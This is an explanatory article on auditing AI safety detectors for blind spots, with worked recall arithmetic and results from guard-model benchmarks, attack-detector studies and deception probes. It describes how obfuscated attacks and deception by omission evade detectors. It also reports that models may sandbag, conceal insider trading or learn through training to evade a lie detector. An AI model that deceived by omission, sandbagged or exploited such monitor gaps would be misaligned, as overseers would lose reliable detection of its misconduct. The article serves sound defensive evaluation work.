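# Auditing learned safety detectors for blind spots in narrow subcategories

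## What a structured blind spot is, and why overall scores hide it

A safety detector is a learned system that flags unsafe content or behaviour. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents) use detectors to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, attempts to get a model to break its rules, and deception by the model itself. They usually judge a detector by one or two overall numbers, such as the share of harmful cases it catches. A detector can do very well on those numbers and still miss nearly every case of one narrow kind. A blind spot, or carve-out, is a subcategory that people can describe in words and in which the detector catches far fewer cases than elsewhere. Auditing a detector for blind spots means measuring it separately on many subcategories, searching for failing ones that nobody listed, and confirming that the gaps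 are real.

### Probes, guard models and monitors

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, whose input is an LLM's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token (fragment of text). Developers train it by running labelled examples through the model and fitting the classifier to predict the labels from the activations. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a deception probe by pairing the same factual sentences with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. Probes need little extra compute to run, because the model computes its activations anyway.

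A guard model is a classifier, now usually an LLM, that labels the text of a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. Developers train it on labelled conversations and often give it a written policy along with the text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such model trained on over 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and many by other models. The model's policy lists categories such as violence, self-harm and copyright violation.

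A monitor watches an AI system while it runs. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a common arrangement in which an LLM reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. The LLM may be a general-purpose model with no special training, given only a prompt describing what to look for. Prompting also works for screening content. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems and found that the best purpose-built guards and the best prompted general models both caught 93–96% of harmful content.

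### What the usual scores measure

Most detectors score each case and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a team tests a deception detector, at one fixed threshold, on 1,000 deceptive responses and 1,000 honest ones. Of the deceptive responses, 980 are of common kinds, such as stating a plain falsehood. The other 20 mislead by omission. Every sentence in them is true, but each response leaves out a fact that would have changed the reader's mind.

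| Response | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, common kinds | 951 | 29 | 980 |
| Deceptive, by omission | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| All deceptive | 952 | 48 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of target cases that the detector flags, here 952 out of 1,000, or 95.2%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags at the same threshold, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen target case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means the scores rank cases no better than chance.

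The figures in the table are invented, but there is a reason for using omission as the example. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) treats omission and fabrication as separate types of deception. The research group EleutherAI, in its *aletheia retrospective*, expects that agents on long tasks may deceive through omission or distorted reporting without making any single claim that is clearly false, and warns that this behaviour is harder to label and detect.

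Overall recall is an average of the recall in each subcategory, weighted by how many cases each contributes:

0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 95.2%

If the detector had caught omissions as reliably as everything else, the total would have been 97%, so an almost complete failure on one kind of deception lowers the total by only 1.8 percentage points. In general, the reduction equals the subcategory's share of the test set multiplied by the gap in recall between it and the other cases. A subcategory that makes up 2% of the set therefore cannot lower the total by more than two points, even at a recall of zero. With 1,000 cases, the 95% margin of error on the total is already about 1.3 points.

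AUROC averages in the same way. Suppose the detector's AUROC is 0.99 on the common kinds and 0.5, no better than chance, on omissions. The overall AUROC is then 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.980, which is only 0.01 lower than on the common kinds. If every omission scored below every honest response, the AUROC on omissions would be 0, but the overall AUROC would still be 0.970.

Computing AUROC for the omissions alone doesn't always reveal the blind spot either. The table gives only one point on their ROC curve, 5% recall at a 2% false-positive rate. If all the missed omissions scored just below the threshold but above nearly every honest response, their AUROC could reach 0.98 even though the deployed detector caught only one in twenty.

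*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, tested probes that screen prompts for cyberattacks and gave each probe a single weighted error across nine test sets. One design, called an attention probe, had an overall error of 3.53% but missed 87.88% of the attacks in very long prompts made mostly of program code. Another probe missed none of those attacks but had a higher overall error, 4.50%, partly because it flagged 6.53% of harmless long prompts and the weighting penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. That weighting is defensible for a product in which real attacks are rare, but a team choosing between the two probes by overall error would have picked the one that missed most of the attacks in long prompts.

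How visible a gap is in an overall score depends on the mix of the test set. Waibl and colleagues gave each of their 11 harm categories 100 prompts, so a system that missed one category entirely would lose nine points of recall, an obvious drop. Missing a narrower kind of request that accounts for five of those prompts would lower recall by less than half a point. Worse, some test sets contain only what people have already noticed. The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports OpenAI's claim that, over five months and tens of millions of trajectories, its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is good evidence about the kinds of misbehaviour employees recognise, but it cannot reveal a kind that both they and the monitor overlook.

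### Random misses and structured misses

The 48 misses in the table include 19 of the 20 cases that mislead by omission. If the misses had fallen at random, they would have included about one. Misses are random in this sense when no property anyone can name predicts them, even if the detector gives the same answer every time. One might come from an odd phrasing and another from an unlucky combination of words. Structured misses are cases that share a property, such as misleading by omission or sitting inside a very long prompt, so someone who knows the property can predict the miss before running the detector.

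The difference matters first because structured misses repeat. Suppose a model deceives its user on ten independent occasions. If misses are random at the overall rate of 4.8%, the chance that the detector misses all ten is about one in fifteen trillion. If all ten are omissions, which the detector misses 95% of the time, the chance is 60%. A detector that looks almost certain to catch repeated misconduct can therefore be of little use against a model that always deceives in the same way.

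Collecting more data from the same source does not help either, because the new sample will also contain about 2% omissions and give a recall near 95.2%. A test set a hundred times larger would shrink the margin of error to about 0.13 points but leave the estimate about the same. Retraining may also leave the gap in place. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. That data contained no long attacks, and the attention probe selected this way missed 87.88% of them.

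Finally, people and models can both exploit a structured miss. An attacker who finds a framing that gets past the detector can reuse it and share it, and a model can learn one through training. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a FAR.AI study, considers using a lie detector to help the people who grade a model's answers during training. A lie that the graders like and the detector misses still earns a better grade than the truth, so training may teach the model to evade the detector instead of to be honest. Once either happens, the 2% share of omissions in the original test set no longer indicates how common omissions are. If half of all deceptions were omissions, the detector in the table would catch 51% of all deceptions at the same threshold.

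### Where blind spots come from

There are at least six possible sources, and a low recall figure does not by itself distinguish them.

- The policy or definition behind the detector excludes the case: a lie detector scores only assertions, as Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, point out, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.
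- The training data contain few examples of the case, or none.
- The detector has learned a surface shortcut, such as a turn of phrase common to most of the harmful training examples, and the missed cases lack it.
- The threshold is wrong for the subcategory, so that its cases score higher than harmless ones but not high enough for a flag.
- The information is absent from what the detector reads, as when a monitor sees an agent's final report but not the file that contradicts it.
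- Someone inserted the gap deliberately, for example by labelling one narrow kind of attack as harmless in the training data.

A real blind spot can have more than one cause. The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks when it was trained without long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to its training data, that miss rate fell to 1.34%, while the overall error fell only from 3.53% to 2.38%. This suggests that missing data was one cause, but the way a probe combines its scores also mattered. Some other designs trained only on short prompts missed under 4% of the long attacks, while a linear probe that averages its score over every token missed 99.13%, because a short harmful request hardly shifts an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens of innocent code.

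*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration of a surface shortcut. The researchers trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, and the probes were about 99% accurate or better on held-back prompts from the same datasets. On two other collections of malicious prompts, the same probes caught between 0% and 43%. To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers rewrote malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, such as turning a request for bomb-making instructions into one about bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. Most of the false alarms disappeared when the researchers paraphrased the harmless prompts so that the wording no longer resembled the training examples. The probes had largely learned how people phrase malicious requests in particular datasets, so they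 often missed malicious requests written in other styles.

This result complicates the use of separately trained probes to test whether information is absent from a model's activations. Natarajan and colleagues ran one standard deception probe on ten datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 on lies told under pressure about facts the model knew to 0.984 on lies the model was explicitly ordered to tell. When they trained a separate probe on each dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Part of the explanation is probably that the activations held the information all along and the standard probe had not learned to use it. But a probe trained and tested on a single dataset can also score that well by picking up the dataset's phrasing, as Wang and colleagues' probes did.

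### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Researchers in medical imaging described the problem before it became a concern for LLM safety. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) observed that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct diseases. The larger groups can dominate accuracy, recall and AUROC, so these scores can be high even when a model does badly on a smaller group. The paper called the presence of such unrecognised groups hidden stratification.

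Their best-known case is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed a chest X-ray model's errors and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for images without one. (A weighted average of the last two would be about 0.91, so the three figures cannot come from exactly the same images.) The model had learned to rely partly on the drain, so it did worst on untreated patients, whose lives a correct reading might save.

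A second example in the same paper is closer to the table above. A hip-fracture model had an AUROC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but it caught only 91.1% of an uncommon type that radiologists call cervical. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases and, by the paper's figures, about seven of the twelve misses. This weakness is much milder than a recall of 5%, as are those in most of the medical examples. The examples show that averages can hide weak groups, but not that near-total failures are common.

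*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reported more extreme figures. An algorithm sorted test images into groups without using patient records or diagnoses. On chest X-rays, it consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. Grouping patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex had revealed no group with accuracy that low. On photographs of skin lesions, one group had an accuracy of 5%. That group contained 721 benign lesions and only 17 malignant ones, so nearly all of its errors must have been false alarms, not missed cancers.

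The problem remains open in medical imaging, where it got its name. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the information hospitals record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to discard nuisance details, which can be the details that distinguish the failing images. This makes it harder for any method that groups images by the network's internal features to find those failures.

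## How often guard models and attack detectors miss whole categories

Researchers can estimate how often detectors miss whole categories only by running many detectors on the same cases and publishing each detector's recall in each category. Three benchmarks do this for guard models across kinds of harmful content, and one study does it for attack detectors across forty kinds of attack. Their categories are mostly broad, such as self-harm or cybercrime, so the results give a fair idea of how often a detector is weak on a whole topic, but much less information about narrow gaps within a topic.

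### Thirty gaps among 494 pairs

BELLS-O is the most careful of these tests. Waibl and colleagues ran 24 systems on harmful requests (the input test) and 23 on requests together with a model's harmful response (the output test). In most of the 11 input categories, they wrote 30 of the 100 harmful prompts by hand, took 40 from existing datasets and had a language model generate the other 30. They paraphrased the generated prompts so that no detector could benefit from recognising the generator's style. Two of the researchers approved every prompt and threw out borderline ones, so a miss in this test is seldom a reasonable disagreement about whether a prompt is harmful. The output test had ten categories. It left out hate speech because those prompts were mostly statements and a model's replies to them added little harm. The researchers ran each test five times on nearly every system.

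In the benchmark, a category is a blind spot for a system if the system's recall there is at least 20 points below its overall recall. The benchmark covered 24 systems on 11 input categories and 23 systems on 10 output categories, for a total of 494 system-category pairs. Thirty of these pairs (6.1%) were blind spots, 21 on input and 9 on output.

These thirty pairs came from 12 of the 24 systems. Microsoft's analyze-text, OpenAI's omni-moderation and Meta's Llama Guard 4 had five each and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard had four, together nearly two thirds of the total. None of the ten systems with the highest recall on input had any. The table shows some of the larger gaps and some in systems that otherwise did well.

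| System | Test | Overall recall | Category | Recall in category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| analyze-text | Input | 52.9% | Cyber | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Output | 82.3% | Integrity and Quality | 43.0% |
| omni-moderation | Output | 69.9% | Harmful Manipulation | 32.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Input | 64.6% | Self-Harm | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Input | 74.0% | Privacy | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Input | 89.5% | Self-Harm | 66.6% |
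| GPT-5 nano | Output | 90.3% | Sexual Content | 67.0% |

Integrity and Quality is the benchmark's name for academic dishonesty, plagiarism, credential fraud and spam. Harmful Manipulation covers scams, phishing, psychological manipulation and misinformation.

GPT-5.2 most resembles the invented detector in the previous section. It caught about nine in ten harmful requests and raised almost no false alarms, but it missed one in three requests about self-harm. Its recall on self-harm was 95.2% when it was also given the harmful response. Adding the response also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's recall on self-harm from 38.2% to 89.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall on privacy from 48.6% to 96.0%. These general-purpose models evidently recognise the topic but fail to treat a short request as harmful. The responses leave much less room for doubt, because an uncensored model wrote them under instructions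 to be as harmful as possible. A company that screens only requests could close most of these gaps by also screening responses.

Other gaps appeared on both tests. Llama Guard 4, omni-moderation and the Nemotron guard each fell at least 20 points short on Integrity and Quality and on Harmful Manipulation, both with the request alone and with the response included. These gaps are therefore less likely to be an accident of wording, but the output test is not an independent check because its cases came from the same requests.

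A general-purpose model's performance as a detector also depends on its prompt. Waibl and colleagues gave all of these models one short instruction asking whether the text was harmful. In separate trial runs, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the input test from 74.5% to 84.5% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Results can also change over time, and fixing the model's version number does not fix everything else the provider runs around it. GPT-5.2's recall on input was 4.3 points lower than in a run about six months earlier, and the researchers could not identify the reason.

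### How much weight the 20-point rule can bear

With about 100 prompts in a category, the 95% interval on its recall extends roughly nine points either way. In all thirty pairs, the whole interval lies below the system's overall recall, so every pair has some shortfall, but its size is less certain. Only the six or seven largest gaps would still exceed 20 points if the true recall were at the top of the interval. Several pairs are very close to the 20-point threshold. A guard called ThinkGuard meets it with a gap of exactly 20.0 points on Integrity and Quality, while GPT-5 nano falls just short with a gap of 19.7 points on hateful requests.

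The five repetitions show that the misses are stable but do not narrow these intervals, because they used the same prompts and the systems gave nearly the same answers each time.

A rough calculation suggests that few of the thirty are flukes, even though the rule does not correct for the number of cells examined. Sampling noise is greatest at a recall of 50%, where the standard error for 100 prompts is five points, so a 20-point drop would be four standard errors. Even if all 494 cells had a true recall of 50%, the chance of any such drop would be about 2%, provided the prompts in a category are independent of each other. Chance matters more for cells near the threshold. Some of them crossed it partly by chance, and their gaps would probably shrink on fresh prompts.

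A more serious problem is that some categories are harder than others. Waibl and colleagues say the rule identifies a weakness in one system, not a category that is hard for all of them. Yet 12 of the 30 pairs are in Integrity and Quality, which had the lowest average recall in both tests, at 65.7% on input and 71.5% on output. The average system's recall there was about 16 points below its overall recall, so a gap only four points larger counted as a blind spot. The guard X-Guard has a blind spot in this category, with a gap of 23.5 points. GPT-5.2's gap on self-harm is slightly smaller, at 22.9 points, but the average system's gap on self-harm was only 4 points, so much more of GPT-5.2's gap is specific to that model.

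A company that has deployed only X-Guard is exposed to the requests it misses, whether or not other guards catch them. The distinction matters when the company considers adding a second system, which can often cover a gap peculiar to X-Guard but not one that most systems share.

The rule also misses the worst detector in the test, Google's ShieldGemma 2B, which caught none of the 100 cyber prompts and none of the 100 privacy prompts. Its overall recall was 18.3%, so no category could fall 20 points below it. Counting cells with a recall under 10% gives a very different list from the rule's thirty. It has twelve cells, eleven from ShieldGemma and one from analyze-text on cyber prompts. The benchmark paper acknowledges that a system equally weak everywhere has no blind spot under the rule, but ShieldGemma's recall was uneven, since it caught 58% of the prompts about chemical, biological, radiological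 and nuclear weapons.

Some of the lowest detection rates may reflect what a product was built to detect. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists four categories in ShieldGemma's taxonomy and 23 in the Nemotron guard's. Analyze-text caught at least 88% of prompts about hate, sexual content, self-harm and harm to minors, but only 13% of those about privacy and 7% of those about cyberattacks. The low rates look more like the result of a narrow scope than of a failure to detect topics the product was meant to cover. Anyone who assumes that a "content safety" filter covers all unsafe content still has a gap in their protection, but the remedy is to buy or build something for the missing topic instead of looking for a fault in the model.

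### Attack detectors have deeper holes

The categories so far describe a request's topic. Attackers also disguise requests, and detection varies far more with the disguise than with the topic. Waibl and colleagues rewrote each of 620 harmful requests with techniques from nine groups. They tested 14 general-purpose models and 5 detectors built for such attacks on the rewritten requests.

GPT-5.2 caught between 88.8% and 96.5% of the attacks in eight of the nine groups. In the ninth, a form of obfuscation, it caught 11.6%. That was also the median for all 19 systems, and 17 of them caught less than half of these attacks. The other two, PIGuard and LLM Guard, caught 90% and 100%, but they also flagged 88% and 100% of harmless requests obfuscated in the same way, so they were reacting to the obfuscation itself.

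The dedicated detectors also had blind spots. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of a public collection of attacks that people had used in practice, but on the benchmark's own set it caught less than 3% in five of the nine groups.

The researchers ran this part of the benchmark only once. They also did not check whether the disguised requests would get a harmful answer out of any model, so some of the missed attacks may not work.

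In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) focused on the contrast between average and worst-case performance. They collected 40 published attack methods, five from each of eight classes. The classes range from optimised prompts and multi-turn manipulation to planted instructions, poisoned memory and backdoors in a model's weights. The targets were five open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. In a held-out subcategory test, the researchers trained each detector on 39 methods and measured its recall on the fortieth, repeating this until every method had been left out once. They set the thresholds for a false-positive rate of about 1%.

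| Detector | Recall over all 40 methods | Recall on its worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier using short sequences (n-grams) | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Linear detector reading all layers | 90.7% | 0.5% |
| MechAudit, the researchers' own design | 81.1% | 50.4% |

The ranking reverses between the two columns. The text classifier would be the best of the three if attackers chose among the forty methods at random, but an attacker who can try several methods and keep whichever works would get past it every time.

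MechAudit takes the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, across all layers, and compares them with stored activations from harmless prompts to the same model. It raises an alert if either of two tests is positive. A tree-based classifier checks for resemblance to known attacks, and a distance measure checks whether the activations are far from the harmless examples. The distance measure can catch attacks that the classifier misses because they are unlike any in the training data. Adding it to the classifier raised recall from 78.4% to 81.1%.

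The averages limit how many of the forty methods the simpler detectors can have mostly missed. The text classifier averaged 92.7% recall, so its shortfalls from 100% add up to 292 percentage points. One method at zero accounts for 100 of those points, and the remaining 192 leave room for at most three more methods with recall below 50%. The same arithmetic allows the linear detector at most six such methods, including its worst. The paper reports that each detector fell below 50% on more than one method, so the text classifier did so on two to four methods and the linear detector on two to six.

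These failures are hard to see when the attack methods are grouped. In a harder version of the test, Guo and colleagues withheld all five methods of a class at once and calculated recall for the class as a whole. MechAudit's recall on its weakest class was 63.8%, and the paper gives 41.3% for the detectors it was compared with. The 41.3% figure is poor, but it doesn't show that some of these detectors caught almost none of the attacks made with a particular method.

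MechAudit's floor of 50.4% is an average over the five target models, so recall on a single model may be lower. The attacks did not adapt to the detector, and the paper makes no claim about attackers who know it is there. A detector that catches half of an attacker's attempts also offers limited protection if the attacker can try again. The plain text classifier's success suggests that many of the forty methods, at least as this team produced them, leave similar traces in the wording. That would make every detector in the table look better than it would against attacks from elsewhere.

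A MechAudit alert means that the model has been exposed to an attack, but it gives almost no information about whether the attack worked. Between 18% and 49% of attempts succeeded, depending on the target model, and the recall figures include the failed attempts. An attack method that a detector misses entirely is therefore not always dangerous.

The study also shows how AUROC can mislead. When the researchers withheld a whole class of attacks and moved the detector to a model they had not calibrated it for, AUROC was still 0.915, but recall at the old threshold was 5.0%.

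### Two more benchmarks of guard models

Harsh and colleagues tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 text samples in eight categories. Several did much worse in some categories than in others. DuoGuard caught 63.6% of unsafe samples overall but only 23.8% of threats. MD-Judge caught 98.9% of violent content but only 43.1% of profanity, while EthicalEye caught 92.3% of profanity but only 18.6% of violent content.

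The labels are weaker than those in BELLS-O. Nearly three quarters of the unsafe samples are labelled unsafe because an automatic toxicity score was above 0.5, and no person confirmed the label. All of the safe samples come from the same source. Qwen Guard, which had the best recall at 84.0%, also flagged about 46% of the safe samples. Some of those flags may be due to wrong labels and some to overreaction by the model, but the data can't be used to separate the two. Because the labels are uncertain, a missed "threat" or "harassment" sample is much weaker evidence of a blind spot than a missed prompt that two people judged plainly harmful.

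*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also known as GuardSet-X, takes its categories from published rules instead of a general list of harms. It draws on more than 150 policy documents, including platform guidelines, company codes of conduct and regulations, and contains generated examples that break or respect each rule. It reports results for 19 guards across eight domains, some of them subdivided, in twelve columns.

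Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of cybersecurity violations but only 3.4% of violations of the GDPR, the European data protection law. An older version, Llama Guard 2, caught 60.2% of the GDPR violations. The newer model was better on social media but worse on most other domains, so upgrading could have created a new blind spot. The stronger guards were usually weakest on code generation, which covers insecure or biased code. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B, for example, had a recall of 54.6% on code generation and at least 74% in every other category.

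Few guards claim to enforce the GDPR or the professional rules for lawyers, so, as with ShieldGemma, a low score in those areas may reflect a difference between the guard's policy and the benchmark's more than a defect in the guard.

The three benchmarks often disagree about the same product. ShieldGemma 2B caught 0% of cyber prompts in the test by Waibl and colleagues and 40.0% in the one by Kang and colleagues. On self-harm, it caught 36.0% in the Waibl test and 96.0% in the one by Harsh and colleagues. Differences in the prompts probably explain part of this, and how each team set up the model may explain the rest. Settings can have a large effect. Qwen Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues found that counting it as safe instead of unsafe cut the model's recall from 84.0% to 46.8%. A figure for one category in one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the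 same category in other traffic.

### What can be said about frequency

The three benchmarks disagree about individual products but give similar totals under the 20-point rule. Only Waibl and colleagues used the rule themselves. For the other two, the counts below come from applying it to the published recall figures. Overall recall for Kang and colleagues is a plain average of the twelve columns.

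| Benchmark | Pairs of system and category | Pairs at least 20 points below overall | Systems with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues | 494 | 30 (6.1%) | 12 of 24 |
| Harsh and colleagues | 112 | 10 (8.9%) | 7 of 14 |
| Kang and colleagues | 228 | 12 (5.3%) | 9 of 19 |

(The second row would be nine pairs on another set of figures in the same paper, which disagrees with the first about one model.)

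Marked weaknesses in broad categories are common. About half of the guards in each benchmark had at least one, and between 5% and 9% of all guard-category pairs met the rule for one. Several products appear in more than one benchmark, so the three estimates are not independent, and none of the teams chose its systems or categories at random. The rule also misses very weak systems. In the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, seven of the 19 guards could not have met it because their average recall was below 20%.

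A near-total miss of a broad category is much rarer, at least in a detector that otherwise works tolerably well. The three benchmarks contain 637 system-category pairs in which the system's overall recall was at least 50%. Recall in the category was below 10% in only one of them, analyze-text on cyber prompts. Such misses are more common for disguised attacks. Waibl and colleagues tested nine groups of techniques, which gives 153 pairs for systems with an overall recall of at least 50%. Recall was below 10% in ten of those pairs. Seven of the ten involve the same obfuscation technique, so they reflect a weakness that many systems share more than a general tendency.

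None of the four papers reports a miss rate for narrow subcategories, such as one type of fraud or one way of asking about self-harm, partly because the samples are too small. Waibl and colleagues' prompt-generation instructions asked for 5 to 15 subtypes in each category. If the hundred prompts in a category were spread evenly over that many subtypes, each subtype would have between 7 and 20. A detector that missed all ten prompts in a subtype could still have a true recall of up to about 28%, and the true recall of one that missed five out of ten would be even less certain.

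Category averages can also hide narrower blind spots. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest recall on the input test, 94.9%, and no blind spot under the rule. It still missed about 56 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, including 15 in hate speech. Its recall for hate speech would be 85% whether those 15 prompts were unrelated or all attacked the same group of people.

Kang and colleagues come closest to the necessary detail, with over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. They report that guard performance varies widely across categories. Even a full table of their results would give miss rates only for rules that someone had written.

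There is also no natural way to count narrow subcategories, so the share a detector fails on depends on how they are divided. One team might split self-harm into ten kinds of request and another into two hundred, by age of the person, method, tone or language, and they would get different shares for the same detector. The attack methods in the study by Guo and colleagues partly avoid this problem because each corresponds to a published technique. The two simpler detectors in that study were largely blind to between 5% and 15% of the methods, but this result covers unfamiliar attacks on five models and can't be carried over to kinds of harmful content. The share for narrow subcategories could be higher or lower than the 5% to 9% found for broad categories.

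## Which kinds of deception the detectors miss

Deception is one of the few targets for which researchers have tested detectors on fairly narrow subcategories. They have built datasets around specific kinds of deception, such as lying under pressure, hiding an ability or leaving out the awkward part of a report, and have run similar probes on many of them. A probe that is almost perfect on one dataset can be worse than chance on another. Researchers disagree about whether performance varies because of the kind of deception or because of other differences between the datasets.

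### The probe most studies start from

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published the standard recipe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. It uses paired honest and deceptive instructions, a method that Natarajan and colleagues later reused, and they applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each statement is the same under both instructions, so only the instruction can make the activations differ. The recipe also ignores the end of each sentence. Natarajan and colleagues explain that a probe given only "The blue whale is the" cannot learn whether the finished statement is true, so it has to rely on the intention that the instruction created.

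To score a new response, the researchers average the probe's output over the response's tokens. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chatbot answers from the Alpaca dataset score above it. The reported AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The tests included a model concealing insider trading, a model playing a deceptive character, and a model deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging).

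The recall figures are less secure. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving give the original recall as at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but they could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of single-token scores, pooled over all the Alpaca answers, although the detector's actual score is an average over a whole answer. When they set the threshold on whole answers, recall fell to 73.2%. The threshold in the released code must therefore have been too low, flagging more than 1% of the harmless answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports another replication, which used only the role-playing test. It obtained an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7%, which the paper describes as matching the original.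 So the recall depends on the test set, how the threshold is computed, or both.

A false-positive rate measured on Alpaca is also weak evidence of how often a detector will flag honest answers in tense or fictional situations. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

### Ten datasets and sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to a smaller model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets of the model's own responses. Five of the ten come from MASK, a benchmark that gives a model a reason to lie, such as a job as a company's spokesperson, and separately checks what the model believes. The table shows the AUROC on half of the datasets and the mean over all ten.

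| Dataset | What the model does when it deceives | Standard probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Persuades a user of something false, as instructed | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK disinformation | Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK doubling down | Stands by a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | Does badly on purpose in a test of its abilities | 0.518 | 0.657 |
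| MASK known facts | Lies under pressure about a fact it knows | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUROC of 0.374 means the probe usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than lies. In one example from MASK, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model told the truth, and the probe flagged the answer. The researchers suspect that the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

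The targeted probes are built the same way but with more specific instructions. They cover sixteen kinds of deception taken from *In the Mind's Eye*, a 1991 book on human performance edited by Druckman and Bjork: overt lies, white lies, partial truths, exaggeration, bluffing, evasion, concealment, pretense, impersonation, tricks, hoaxes, false alarms, forgery, counterfeit evidence, backstabbing (telling listeners what they want to hear) and dishonesty under pressure. For each kind, a language model wrote a pair of instructions. The partial-truth pair, for example, asks either for the complete truth or for part of it with important details left out. The researchers had reason to concentrate on the instructions, which explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes trained with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The facts explained 2.5% and the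 layer 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

A better instruction helps a single general probe only a little. The researchers chose the probe that scored best on 150 held-out responses from three of the datasets, and its mean AUROC over all ten was 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the standard probe. The figure of 0.797 comes from choosing a different targeted probe for each dataset after seeing how every probe had scored there. The researchers call this a post-hoc oracle, and the figure is optimistic because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

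Luck could account for part of the gain. MASK known facts has 84 honest and 125 deceptive responses, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. If sixteen equally good probes had independent errors of that size, the best would beat their average by about 0.07. Real probes make similar errors on the same responses, so luck adds less than that, but the whole gain over the standard probe is only 0.108.

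To check that the choice was not all luck, the researchers split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked it on the other. The chosen probe also came first on the second half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice among sixteen. On MASK known facts, the same probe came first in nine out of ten splits, so most of that gain is probably real. On the doubling-down dataset, the rankings in the two halves were only weakly correlated (0.20), so the 0.727 in the table is less reliable.

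In deployment there are no labels to guide the choice of probe, so a team has to choose one based on the kind of deception it expects. Natarajan and colleagues tested this approach with a synthetic dataset for each of the sixteen kinds. The probe made for each kind beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 datasets and was among the best three on 8 of them, so knowing the kind in advance helps, but not reliably. Training the standard probe with more varied instructions does not seem to be a substitute for knowing the kind. When Cooney and colleagues tried the wider range of training instructions from this work, the median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest cases left unflagged) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

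### Misleading people without saying anything false

A true statement can deceive. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) takes an example from the American perjury case Bronston v. United States. When an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, he replied that "the company" had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but it hid that he had also had personal accounts.

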